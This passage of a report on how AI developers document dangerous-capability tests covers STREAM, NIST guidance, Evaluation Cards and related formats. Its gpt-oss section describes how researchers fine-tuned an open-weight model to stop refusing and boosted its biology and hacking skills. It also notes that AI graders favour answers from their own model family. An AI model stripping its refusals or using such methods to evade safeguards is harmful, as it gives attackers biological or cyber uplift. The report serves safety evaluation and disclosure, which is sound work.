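New tools can also undo the protection that comes from filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this filtering one of the most durable safeguards for open-weight models, because an attacker can't reactivate a skill that the model never learned. But the model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it later. If Pellworth connected the assistant to a library of virology papers, a low score on a test without search would be poor evidence of what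 it could now explain.

Pellworth could guard against unannounced changes to a hosted model or its filters by asking for a fixed version, where the developer offers one, and rerunning the same hundred questions every week. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) discusses a more technical safeguard, zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a provider prove that one fixed, private model achieved a stated result without revealing the model's weights. Pellworth would still need some assurance that the same model was answering its technicians.

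Companies that host their own copy of a model don't receive corrections automatically. Meta fixed an error in Muse Glimmer's chat template, the formatting that surrounds each message, after some people had already downloaded the model. The old template could give the model conflicting instructions about how hard to reason, so those users had to download the files again.

Hosts also often compress a model to fit their hardware. Meta measured an average loss of 0.2% for one compressed version of Muse Glimmer and 1.0% for another across 15 benchmarks. As with the two invented models that both scored 50%, the average could hide uneven results. A 1% average loss could in principle be a 15% loss on one benchmark and none on the other 14.

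### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a modified version could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. A determined attacker could train the model to stop refusing.

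OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and kept its general abilities intact. To make it as capable as possible in biology, they trained it further with a web browser and expert data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

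The released model refused to answer one set of long biology questions about how to create a threat, so it scored zero. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the expert baseline of about 20%. But it did worse than experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even after training on examples designed to improve that skill.

Wallace and colleagues compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. In SecureBio's tests, the two models performed about equally overall. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach High either.

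The cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing rarely helped. Every version scored 0% in simulated networks when given no hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browsing tool. An ordinary deployer might add a browser without considering that it could change the model's dangerous capabilities.

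OpenAI gave only its own model this special training, so its comparison underestimated what attackers could get from other open-weight models. This probably made gpt-oss look worse, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the release added little new biological risk. A more serious worry is that OpenAI may not have found the model's limit, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not put back the hazardous documents it had filtered out earlier. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent.

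The study gives deployers something close to an upper bound on how dangerous fine-tuning could make gpt-oss-120b in biology. If Pellworth fine-tuned the model on technicians' questions, the result would be unlikely to be more dangerous than the version OpenAI trained with a large budget and expert help. Pellworth could reasonably skip a new biological capability test, but it would still have to check whether the model refused the requests it should. The bound gets weaker as people build better tools around the same weights.

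### Newer reports on modified models

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer was known to have published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. Tse and colleagues recommend that every developer treat such tests as a necessary step before releasing a frontier open-weight model, and compare the results with those of existing models to estimate how much risk the new one adds.

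The framework's example of a careful release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the testers a chance to find problems while the company could still hold the weights back. But the framework describes only the order of events, not what the partners found, so it doesn't help a deployer judge the model.

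Meta ran biology and chemistry tests on Muse Glimmer, but inferred that its cyber and loss-of-control risks were moderate or lower because it was generally weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. This inference makes sense for the model as released, but it is less convincing given that anyone can download the model and retrain it for hacking. The card gives no results for a maliciously fine-tuned version.

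Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on SecureBio's virology test. If Meta scored the test the same way as OpenAI, that is above the 31% OpenAI uses as its High threshold. Meta's reassurance rests partly on the higher scores of larger open-weight models, including Kimi K3 at 48.0%. An attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But Wallace et al. and Tse et al. both warn that a series of small increases could add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable.

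Developers have also tested new versions of closed models. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse security researchers less often, and assessed its capabilities separately before launch. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the model, like GPT-5.6 Sol, was High but not Critical. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers an updated model that outside developers could connect to their own tools. In both cases, customers get results for a model close to the one they are buying, but those results don't cover changes they make themselves.

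### Do deployers use the documents?

There is little evidence about what deployers do with published results. Chae and colleagues found that 498 of their 500 models had a model card and 376 had safety-specific information. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered safety and governance. This might mean people choose models without paying much attention to the documentation, but the researchers measured quality crudely, by counting keywords, and sampled only models that were already popular. They also didn't study what people did after reading the cards.

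No published study appears to have tested whether dangerous-capability results lead deployers to make different or better decisions. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how adopters use these documents but did not test their account. Interviews for a proposed format called Evaluation Cards come closer to addressing the question.

That gap matters because mandatory disclosure has a poor reputation in other fields. In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that it usually fails, including in loan documents and medical consent forms. People often don't read what they receive, struggle to understand it, or can't connect it to the choice they face. More information can make all of these problems worse. A 217-page safety report is open to the same complaint, and meeting demands for results by task, language and test condition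 would make it longer.

The usual reply is that a deployer, unlike a consumer signing a form, has staff, buys repeatedly, and can question the seller or write conditions into a contract. It can also rely on specialists who read the reports for everyone else. This is fairly convincing for a bank or a hospital network, but less so for Pellworth. Its former technicians can judge whether the assistant has misdiagnosed a dead cell culture, but they have no special insight into whether a model is close to helping someone design a pathogen. Their expertise is most useful for the parts of the decision that Pellworth could test for itself.

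A fairly inexpensive experiment could settle some of this. Researchers could give several groups of deployers the same model and ask them to build the same product. One group would get only the threshold finding, another the full system card, and a third a short table of results linked to settings they could change. Specialists who didn't know which document each group had received would compare the access rules, tools and filters the groups chose.

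## Checklists for reporting how a test was run

Clinical researchers responded to incomplete trial reports by agreeing on CONSORT, a list of what every report should contain. The machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, applies the same idea to benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A developer can use it as a checklist while writing a model report, and an outsider can use it to grade the finished report.

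The three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, merged their drafts, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late draft to grade the same two model reports, to check that the wording led them to similar grades. The team wanted a standard that a safety team could meet with little extra work. Many items therefore need only a few sentences, and the reporting template is three pages long.

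### The six categories

Three of STREAM's 28 criteria concern threat relevance. Developers have to explain which attacker and capability a test is about, and which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that capability. They also have to show a sample question and answer, but they can black out dangerous details as long as readers can still see how hard the question is.

Nine criteria cover how the testers built and marked the test, including the number of questions, the answer format and where the answer key came from. If people marked the answers, readers need to know their qualifications, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model did, readers need to know which model, what instructions it had, and whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their own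 model family and mark them more generously.

The elicitation category covers the exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing limits. For performance, developers report summary figures (usually the average and the best run), the uncertainty around them, and any results under other conditions, such as with fewer safeguards or more tools.

Developers have to report a human baseline as carefully as the model's score, describing who took the test, how well they did, how much time they had and what motivated them. Experts who rushed would score too low and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer some other comparison.

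The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for the whole report. They cover the overall conclusion and the evidence behind it, what would have changed that conclusion, how much better the model might do in the next three to six months, how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements. For open-weight models, which a developer can't recall, the forecast has to extend 12 to 24 months ahead.

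A developer gets half a point for providing the minimum on a criterion, and a full point for also providing all or most of the extra detail. The table shows both levels for three criteria.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Say whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | Also give the score ranges, justify them, and say whether the testers set them before or after the test |
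| Safeguards during testing | Say which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get round them | Also describe how hard the testers tried, or why they didn't try |
| What would have changed the conclusion | Say which results or other evidence would have changed it significantly | Also say whether the developer registered this in advance, in public or with a credible third party |

Each criterion comes with a model answer from an invented developer. For the last criterion in the table, this developer told the British and American AI institutes before testing that it would raise the model's risk rating if at least three of these five things happened:

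- The model beat the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It improved novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Red-teamers got past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- It caused a "major" increase in threat in four or more of the scenarios the developer tested internally.
- More than half of an expert panel thought it needed stronger safeguards.

Readers could see from such a list how close the model came to a higher rating, and one for Claude Mythos 5.2 would have answered thezvi's question. Anthropic says it can't yet specify the decisive tests in advance. Reed and colleagues have a reasonable answer. They accept that a company may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and ask only for an indicative list that it can revise as new information comes in.

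### Good reporting of a poor test

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard even if its tests were highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to discover the flaws. For example, a developer that chose its threshold after seeing the scores could still get full credit for the threshold criterion by disclosing this. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

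In the sample answer on elicitation, for example, an invented developer generates five answers to each question and keeps the highest-scoring one. It also gives the model up to three more attempts at questions it did badly on. An attacker without the marking scheme couldn't do either, so the score may overstate how much the model would help him. But because the developer describes the procedure, a reader can notice the problem and discount the score.

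A developer could also run an excellent test and get a poor grade, because STREAM counts only what is in the model report. If a benchmark's paper gives expert scores but the model report omits them, the developer gets no credit for them. This rule is sensible for deployers, who are unlikely to look for the paper, but it means that a low grade can reflect omissions that a specialist could fill in within minutes. Developers can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if they include a third-party attestation, in which an independent body confirms that it has seen those details.

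### The audit of three reports from 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available at the time.

For most of the tests, two analysts separately went through every part of a criterion, noted the passages that met it, and wrote a short reason for the grade. All three authors then discussed the grades and settled a few persistent disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

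OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The totals differ because some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives. Three apply if people grade the test, and a different three apply if an AI model does. Three more apply if there is a human baseline, and two others if there isn't. At most 23 criteria (28 − 3 − 2) therefore apply to a single test. The criteria about graders don't apply to a multiple-choice test, which leaves 20. Without a human baseline, the totals fall to 22 for a test that needs a grader and 19 for a multiple-choice test.

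This explains the 22 and the 19, but the other two totals may have been swapped. OpenAI's 11 of 20 was for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which should have had 23 applicable criteria. Anthropic's 11 of 23 was for a set of laboratory questions that are normally multiple-choice, which should have had 20. Reed and colleagues may have counted something differently. If the totals were swapped, OpenAI met 48% of the criteria and Anthropic 55%, rather than 55% and 48%, so the fractions aren't a reliable way to rank the two companies.

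Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one test in the three reports, and eight of those were met fully. A developer could therefore improve its reporting a lot by copying what its competitors already do. Some improvements are trivial, such as copying the number of questions and the experts' scores from a benchmark's original paper. Google could have filled in its missing virology baseline this way.

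No report met any of the other seven criteria, even in part. Reed and colleagues name three of them: a sample question, a detailed account of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. The lack of a sample question matters most for private tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 covered a test of 33 private questions about biological weapons and how to make them. Readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, and these skills would help an attacker in very different ways. One redacted question would have made this clearer with little risk of future models memorising the test.

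Developers may have had good reasons for some of the omissions, since a full description of elicitation could help attackers or reveal commercial secrets. Secrecy seems a weaker reason for not stating which results would have led to a higher risk rating.

The audit has some weaknesses. All three auditors had helped write STREAM, so they had an interest in showing that developers needed it, although the companies' chance to object gives some protection against bias. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's report. The sample was also small and came from companies that were already relatively open, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole reports its tests.

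Reports have also changed since spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that they were becoming more detailed, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra supports this, since it states thresholds and gives refusal-adjusted scores. Someone grading the card with STREAM would still have to check how many thresholds Astra needed to cross for a higher rating, and whether OpenAI had registered those thresholds with anyone beforehand.

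### Guidance from governments

STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though its authors think it would be fairly easy to extend. Government guidance covers more subjects. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices written by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

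The draft is mainly for technical staff, including those at deployers, but NIST also invited comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists who use test results without running tests themselves. The comment period closed on 31 March.

A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, explains a problem that STREAM leaves open. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is expected performance on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). The two can differ, and testers have to calculate them differently.

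STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty, but doesn't specify which kind of accuracy it should describe. In its model answers, the invented developer reports an average score of 47.3%, a standard deviation of 8.2 points and, from ten runs, a 95% confidence interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. A reader can reconstruct the interval:

8.2 ÷ √10 ≈ 2.6

47.3 ± 2 × 2.6 ≈ 42.1 to 52.5

The interval therefore seems to measure how much the score varied when the developer reran the same questions. It doesn't allow for the chance that other questions would have been easier or harder. If the test had 48 questions, as in another of STREAM's examples, the interval for similar new questions could be as wide as 34% to 61%. Deployers need the wider interval because their users won't ask the same questions as the test.

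NIST also tried a regression method, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 leading models and three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A developer could use it to report the interval that deployers need, but would have to explain the calculation to most of them.

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their own best-practice document in 2026, which still refers readers to the draft of AI 800-2. It is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests that someone else has designed. It doesn't cover uplift studies, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still not know whether a score of 56% should affect a release. It also leaves most problems specific to agent tests to other guides.

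Its advice on running tests is more detailed than STREAM's in some places. Evaluators should try out prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another. A score on the same questions they used to adjust the prompts would probably overstate how well the model would do on new ones. In a dangerous-capability test, overstating the score is at least a cautious mistake, but it is worse for a deployer that wants to know how accurate a product will be.

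As a rule of thumb, the network suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score, though evaluators with a very large test could use a higher proportion. Using fewer questions makes the score less precise. A quarter of SecureBio's virology test is about 80 questions. For a model that gets 56% right, using only that many would raise the margin of error from about 5 percentage points either way to about 11.

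The network also recommends trying two to five questions first and checking that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores. This would help deployers that host their own models notice damage from compression, software bugs or a faulty chat template, but so few questions are enough to find only a serious fault. An undamaged model that normally gets 80% right would get three or fewer out of five about a quarter of the time. A deployer would do better with 50 or 100 questions, and would need the developer's report to describe the settings behind the published score.

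Canada's post in the network's series does cover interpretation. ISED wants every evaluator to explain a test's purpose, the kind of use it represents, its limits, and any relationship with the company whose model is being tested. A deployer needs no knowledge of biology to use the last item, which could reveal that a developer paid for an apparently independent test.

ISED also directs evaluators to a report template from CAISI and expects such templates to become more common. It wants them to remain flexible, because rigid formats could encourage developers to write to satisfy the form. NIST has a separate project on documenting datasets and models in general. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), NIST was still asking how to fit descriptions of tests into its templates.

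### What a deployer could use

Pellworth could use two items on these checklists, the model version and the active safeguards, to check whether a result applies to the product it can buy. Results under other conditions, another item, could show how much web search raises a dangerous-capability score, which Pellworth would want to know before connecting the assistant to a library of virology papers. But STREAM gives developers full credit for explaining why they ran no such comparison.

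A sample question might help Pellworth more than it expects, because its former technicians could compare the sample with the questions customers send every day. If they look alike, Pellworth should expect the developer's filters to block some ordinary customers, and should test for this before signing a contract. The developer's forecast is also useful for planning, because if the next model will probably cross a threshold, it may come with stricter filters or checks on who is using it.

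The evidence that would have changed the conclusion is harder for a small company to use. Pellworth cannot judge whether a 30-point improvement among novices is the right threshold. But if the model had met two of the five conditions in STREAM's example, Pellworth would at least know that meeting one more would have raised the rating.

Much of the rest is for specialists. In one of STREAM's examples, the human graders scored 0.81 for agreement on a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. Pellworth would not know what to do with this number or with the prompt for an automated grader, but it could still benefit if a specialist read them and warned everyone that the marking was unreliable. The number of criteria a report meets is a poor guide for deployers, because a description of how the developer recruited its graders counts as much as a description of the safeguards.

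McCaslin and colleagues' template first gives the facts that apply to all the tests, including the model versions, safeguards, conclusions and forecasts, and then the details of each test. A deployer with only an hour could read just the first part and get most of what it can use.

Pellworth would not learn from either part how the model performs in Portuguese. STREAM has no criterion for results by language or by stage of an attack, so a developer could satisfy every applicable criterion with a single overall score for each test. The International Network comes closer by advising evaluators to identify the components of a skill and, where possible, measure them separately. But its advice covers how to design and run a test, and a developer that followed it could still publish only the total.

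## Formats that break results down

Several research groups have proposed formats that keep the parts of a score beside the total. Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, is the most developed. It is a website, not a form for developers to fill in. Its software collects published scores, matches them with descriptions of the tests and models, and warns readers about missing information. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, explain how it works and report what it found. (Reuel also led the earlier study of what developers publish about bias and performance disparity.)

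### Tracing a score through five levels

Leaderboards and model cards usually list a model, a test and a score. Evaluation Cards places each score on a path with up to five levels. The table shows this path for the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

| Level | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related tests of the same skill, or with a shared origin | MATH |
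| Composite | A named collection of tests that someone publishes together | Artificial Analysis, a company's ranking of models |
| Benchmark | One test with its own questions and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | One part of that test | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that GPT-5's 99.4% "on MATH" covers one part of one version of MATH, as reported by one company, Artificial Analysis. Without the path, a reader might take it for a score on the whole MATH family. Three organisations had published GPT-5 scores on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 98.9% also came from Artificial Analysis, and Reuel and colleagues don't explain why it differs from the 99.4% in their example. One figure may be for the advanced split and the other for the whole test.

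The software also separates averages into their component scores. For example, Stanford's HELM project gave GPT-4o a mean score of 63.4% across five tests. On one of them, a set of exam questions called MMLU-Pro, the model scored 71.3%. Evaluation Cards records the five results separately, so readers can compare the 71.3% with other organisations' MMLU-Pro scores. It still displays the mean but leaves it out of rankings.

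The metric level would be especially useful for dangerous-capability tests. It would have put OpenAI's 59% and SecureBio's 44% for o3 on the virology test under different scoring rules, so nobody would have mistaken one for a correction of the other. But none of the five levels covers safeguards or the expertise of the person asking. Readers would have to look for those in the set-up details, if anyone had recorded them.

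### Four signals

Each score comes with four kinds of information about how far to trust it, which Reuel and colleagues call signals.

Reproducibility means that someone else could run the test again. The software checks for the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For agent tests, it also checks for the software around the model, the test plan and the limits on the run. It flags any result with missing details and lists the gaps. These requirements are minimal enough that a dangerous-capability score could meet them without any record of whether the model's refusals were on.

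Completeness measures how much documentation a benchmark has. The software checks 28 fields, including the test's purpose, intended uses and known limitations, and gives each a value between 0 and 1. The completeness score is the unweighted average of these values, so the name of a scoring rule counts as much as a description of the test's limitations.

Provenance covers who reported the score (the developer, an outside party or both together), whether anyone else has reported it, and which risks are associated with the benchmark. Reporters state their own relationship with the developer, and the software does not verify it.

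Comparability is about disagreement. The software flags a model's scores on the same benchmark and metric if

(highest score − lowest score) ÷ (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

The software gives a warning when two percentages differ by more than five points, whether they come from different set-ups or different reporters. The threshold is the same however many questions a test has. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit knowledge, four changed answers would trigger a warning, while on a test with 10,000 questions, a four-point gap would almost certainly be real but wouldn't trigger one.

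Evaluation Cards gives no grades or pass marks. Reuel and colleagues wanted to make gaps visible without enforcing a standard, and they let readers decide whether a score is good enough for a particular use.

### Readers and interviews

The site has two modes, which display the same records differently. Research mode lists the missing settings and shows how the scoring worked. Summary mode, the default, is for regulators, policy staff and other readers without technical training. It displays the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented" instead of naming the missing fields. It also explains in plain language what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

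Reuel and colleagues mention deployers among the readers of test results, but their three example users are a technical evaluator, a policy official and a developer checking its own documentation before a release. Neither mode is designed for deployers alone. Pellworth would probably start with summary mode to help it rule out irrelevant tests. It would then need the technical settings from research mode to judge whether a score applied to its own product. It couldn't learn from either mode what its ordering tool adds to the risk.

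The researchers interviewed technical and policy specialists between February and April 2026. The paper gives the number of interviews as 10 in some places and 12 in others, and its participant table has 12 entries. Nearly all the technical evaluators brought up reproducibility. The policy specialists wanted clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. Participants also tried the tool and generally liked it, and one said it was "better than all of these other means" of reviewing results.

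The researchers found the participants through their own networks, and seven of the 12 listed in the table worked in North America. None of the job descriptions mentions choosing a model for a product. The interviewers asked what decisions participants were trying to make with test results, but the published findings mostly cover what information participants wanted. The findings therefore don't settle whether better documents lead deployers to make better decisions.

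### The audit of published results

On 4 June 2026, the collection contained 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Reuel and colleagues used it to measure how well people report tests in general.

The researchers counted each combination of model, benchmark and metric once and found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. The maximum answer length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked a test plan and limits. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the researchers could compare developers' own reports with those of outsiders. The outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields, and the developers had filled in none.

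These figures describe only what reached the database. A developer might have reported the temperature in a long PDF, while the database took the score from a leaderboard that omitted the temperature. The researchers attribute the gaps to the public record rather than to their platform. That is fair for someone who relies on leaderboards, but developers may have published the missing settings elsewhere.

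The median completeness score for benchmarks was 10.7%, equivalent to three of 28 fields. This figure needs even more caution because the collection had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. An AI-assisted tool called Auto-BenchmarkCards wrote those descriptions from papers and public repositories. In GPT-5's results, benchmarks with a matching description scored 93%, and the others scored 11%. Since about two-thirds of all benchmarks had no match, the median falls among the unmatched ones. A benchmark with an excellent paper could score 11% because the tool hadn't processed it yet.

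Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. This is probably the most useful finding for deployers, because a second report is the simplest check on a first. Agent benchmarks had the highest share of results that came only from the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But "safety" here means tests of harm avoidance, toxicity and resistance to attack, so the low figure is weak evidence about who checks biological-weapons tests. The researchers had an AI model sort the benchmarks by name alone, then corrected its mistakes by hand, such as filing JudgeBench, a test of AI judges, under law.

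When several organisations reported scores on the same metric, they often disagreed. The gap was above the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 such groups (51.9%). These groups are a tiny share of the more than 50,000 combinations in the collection, and they aren't a random sample. People may be more likely to retest a model when they doubt the original score. Only 7.2% of the pairs with more than one reporter showed a disagreement, probably because many of those reporters hadn't used the same metric. The 51.9% is therefore good evidence that disagreement is common when several organisations report the same metric, but not that half of all published scores are wrong.

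Some disagreements between reported scores may come from mismatched models or tests. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models. The matching software was checked on 200 names each of models, metrics and benchmarks, and was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Matching errors can create false disagreements by merging two tests, or hide real ones by splitting one test in two.

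The collection also over-represents English-language tests and leading models, and it covers only language models. It takes results from test software, leaderboards and volunteers, so a biology score that appears only in a system card is missing unless someone has contributed it. Pellworth could use the site to check a developer's claims about general ability, but would still have to read the system card for most dangerous-capability results.

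### Four other formats

Much of the data behind Evaluation Cards comes from Every Eval Ever, a shared data format and public repository for test results. Each record identifies the model, the test, the scoring rule, the score, who ran the test and that organisation's relationship with the developer. In one example that Reuel and colleagues reproduce, the software company Writer tested Kimi K2 Thinking on difficult science questions and recorded a score of 84.3%. The format can store the result on each question as well as the overall score. Converters turn the output of several common testing programs into these records.

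Despite the similar name, *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) is a separate proposal for a short summary of one model. It is based on a review of 68 papers about problems in reporting. Each card lists the languages tested and gives each benchmark score with its metric and prompting method. It also has sections for safety tests and outside risk assessments. The researchers want each card to come with a clear way to challenge its claims and a named team responsible for replying.

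Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found a safety score of 80.6, averaged over six datasets with no separate results, so they couldn't tell whether the model was weak on toxicity, bias or something else. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found an announcement that training had covered 119 languages, but had to work out from the benchmarks which ones the model had been tested in, and arrived at 63. Portuguese and Vietnamese are on that list, but the card has no score for either, so Pellworth would learn only that the model had been tested in them. Dhar and colleagues call the format preliminary and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown it to be useful.

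*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) provides 27 questions for describing a test instead of a model. They cover who made the test, what it measures, where its data came from, how the scoring works and how reliable it is. Many model reports could then refer to the same factsheet. The example factsheet for HumanEval, a programming test, includes warnings that the test has only 164 problems, that the wording of the prompt can change results by 10%, and that models may have seen the public answers in training. A deployer could use those warnings for any model that takes the test. For a dangerous-capability test, a factsheet could explain the answer format and the expert baseline once, and system cards would need to add only what differed.

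An audit card describes the people and conditions behind a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to describe their expertise, the scope of the test, their methods, their access to the model, any conflicts of interest and any outside review. It also asks them to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limits. This information could go in a section of an ordinary system card.

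Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, on nine items worth 0 to 2 points each. The average score was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on the scope of the test (1.25), but badly on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Google's four documents averaged between 0.56 and 1.44, so documents from the same company can differ widely in how much they contain.

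None of the 20 reports explained what would make its results out of date. Staufer and colleagues suggest examples such as substantial fine-tuning, a change in the system's components or a new setting for its use. Such an explanation would be one of the most useful additions for a deployer. If a report stated that its results no longer applied once someone connected the model to a search tool, Pellworth would know this before connecting its protocol library.

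| Format | What it describes | Finest level of detail | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Published results, with warnings about gaps | One scoring rule on one part of a test | Live website, run by volunteers |
| Every Eval Ever | Individual test runs | One question | Shared repository that supplies Evaluation Cards |
| EvalCards | One model's results | One benchmark score and its prompting method | Preliminary format with three examples by its designers |
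| Eval Factsheets | One test | The test as a whole, without a model's results | Public templates and three examples by its designers |
| Audit Cards | The evaluators and their working conditions | One evaluation | Proposal that its designers used to score 20 reports |

The formats mostly complement each other. A deployer could read an Eval Factsheet to understand a test, an Every Eval Ever record to see a model's results, and an Audit Card to judge the testers. Reading all three would be a lot of work for a small company, which is the best argument for a site that combines them.

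### A safety card for open-weight models

People who download a model may have no contact with its developer, and the documentation can get lost when others modify and republish the model. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for this situation, based on their survey of 500 Hugging Face models.

Only 106 of the models, or 21.2%, had an acceptable use policy. The researchers' keyword search found terms about information security in the cards for 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in those for 256, and terms about bias in those for 183. Meta's and Google's cards had relatively many of these terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. A keyword can appear in a one-line disclaimer as well as in a test result, so the number of models with reported test results for weapons risks may be far below 256.

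The proposed card puts a model's history before its scores. Developers would disclose which earlier models it came from, whether another model generated its training data or judged its answers, and how it learned to behave safely. They would also describe how the model responded to realistic attempts at misuse, including known failures. Pellworth could check the card before choosing a modified model. If the model had learned to refuse requests by copying another model, Pellworth could look up the other model's known weaknesses and test for them.

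Benchmark scores are optional. Chae and colleagues argue that readers can't fully understand a model's safety without knowing what influenced it. That is reasonable for refusals, which can pass from one model to another along with their faults, but less convincing for dangerous capabilities. A model's ancestry can suggest extensive virology knowledge, but someone still has to test for it.

The researchers also want the card to work with a use policy and a licence. Apache 2.0, the licence they saw most often, gives users rights so broad that, in the researchers' view, it leaves no room for a separate ban on harmful uses. Their revised version would make the use policy part of the licence. They haven't tested whether any of this reduces misuse, but they suggest studies comparing misuse rates for well-documented and poorly documented models.

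### A sample record

None of these formats has ready-made rows for the conditions that matter most in a dangerous-capability test. The record below is an illustration, and its model, test and figures are all invented.

A developer tests a model called Larch on 120 questions about laboratory protocols, and two biologists mark the answers. In the base run, the questions are in English and use a specialist's wording, the safeguards are off, and the model gets one attempt. The task rows break down the base run's results by task. Each row below them gives the result of a run that differs from the base run only in the condition listed, except the last, where two conditions differ.

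| Condition | Setting | Correct | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base run | All tasks | 60 of 120 | 50% | 41–59% |
| Task | Planning | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Task | Finding faults | 20 of 40 | 50% | 35–65% |
| Task | Scaling up | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Language | Portuguese | 54 of 120 | 45% | 36–54% |
| Language | Vietnamese | 42 of 120 | 35% | 27–44% |
| User expertise | Questions in a novice's words | 48 of 120 | 40% | 32–49% |
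| Safeguards | Standard filters on | 3 of 120 | 2.5% | 1–7% |
| Attempts | Correct at least once in ten | 90 of 120 | 75% | 67–82% |
| Language and safeguards | Vietnamese, standard filters on | 12 of 120 | 10% | 6–17% |

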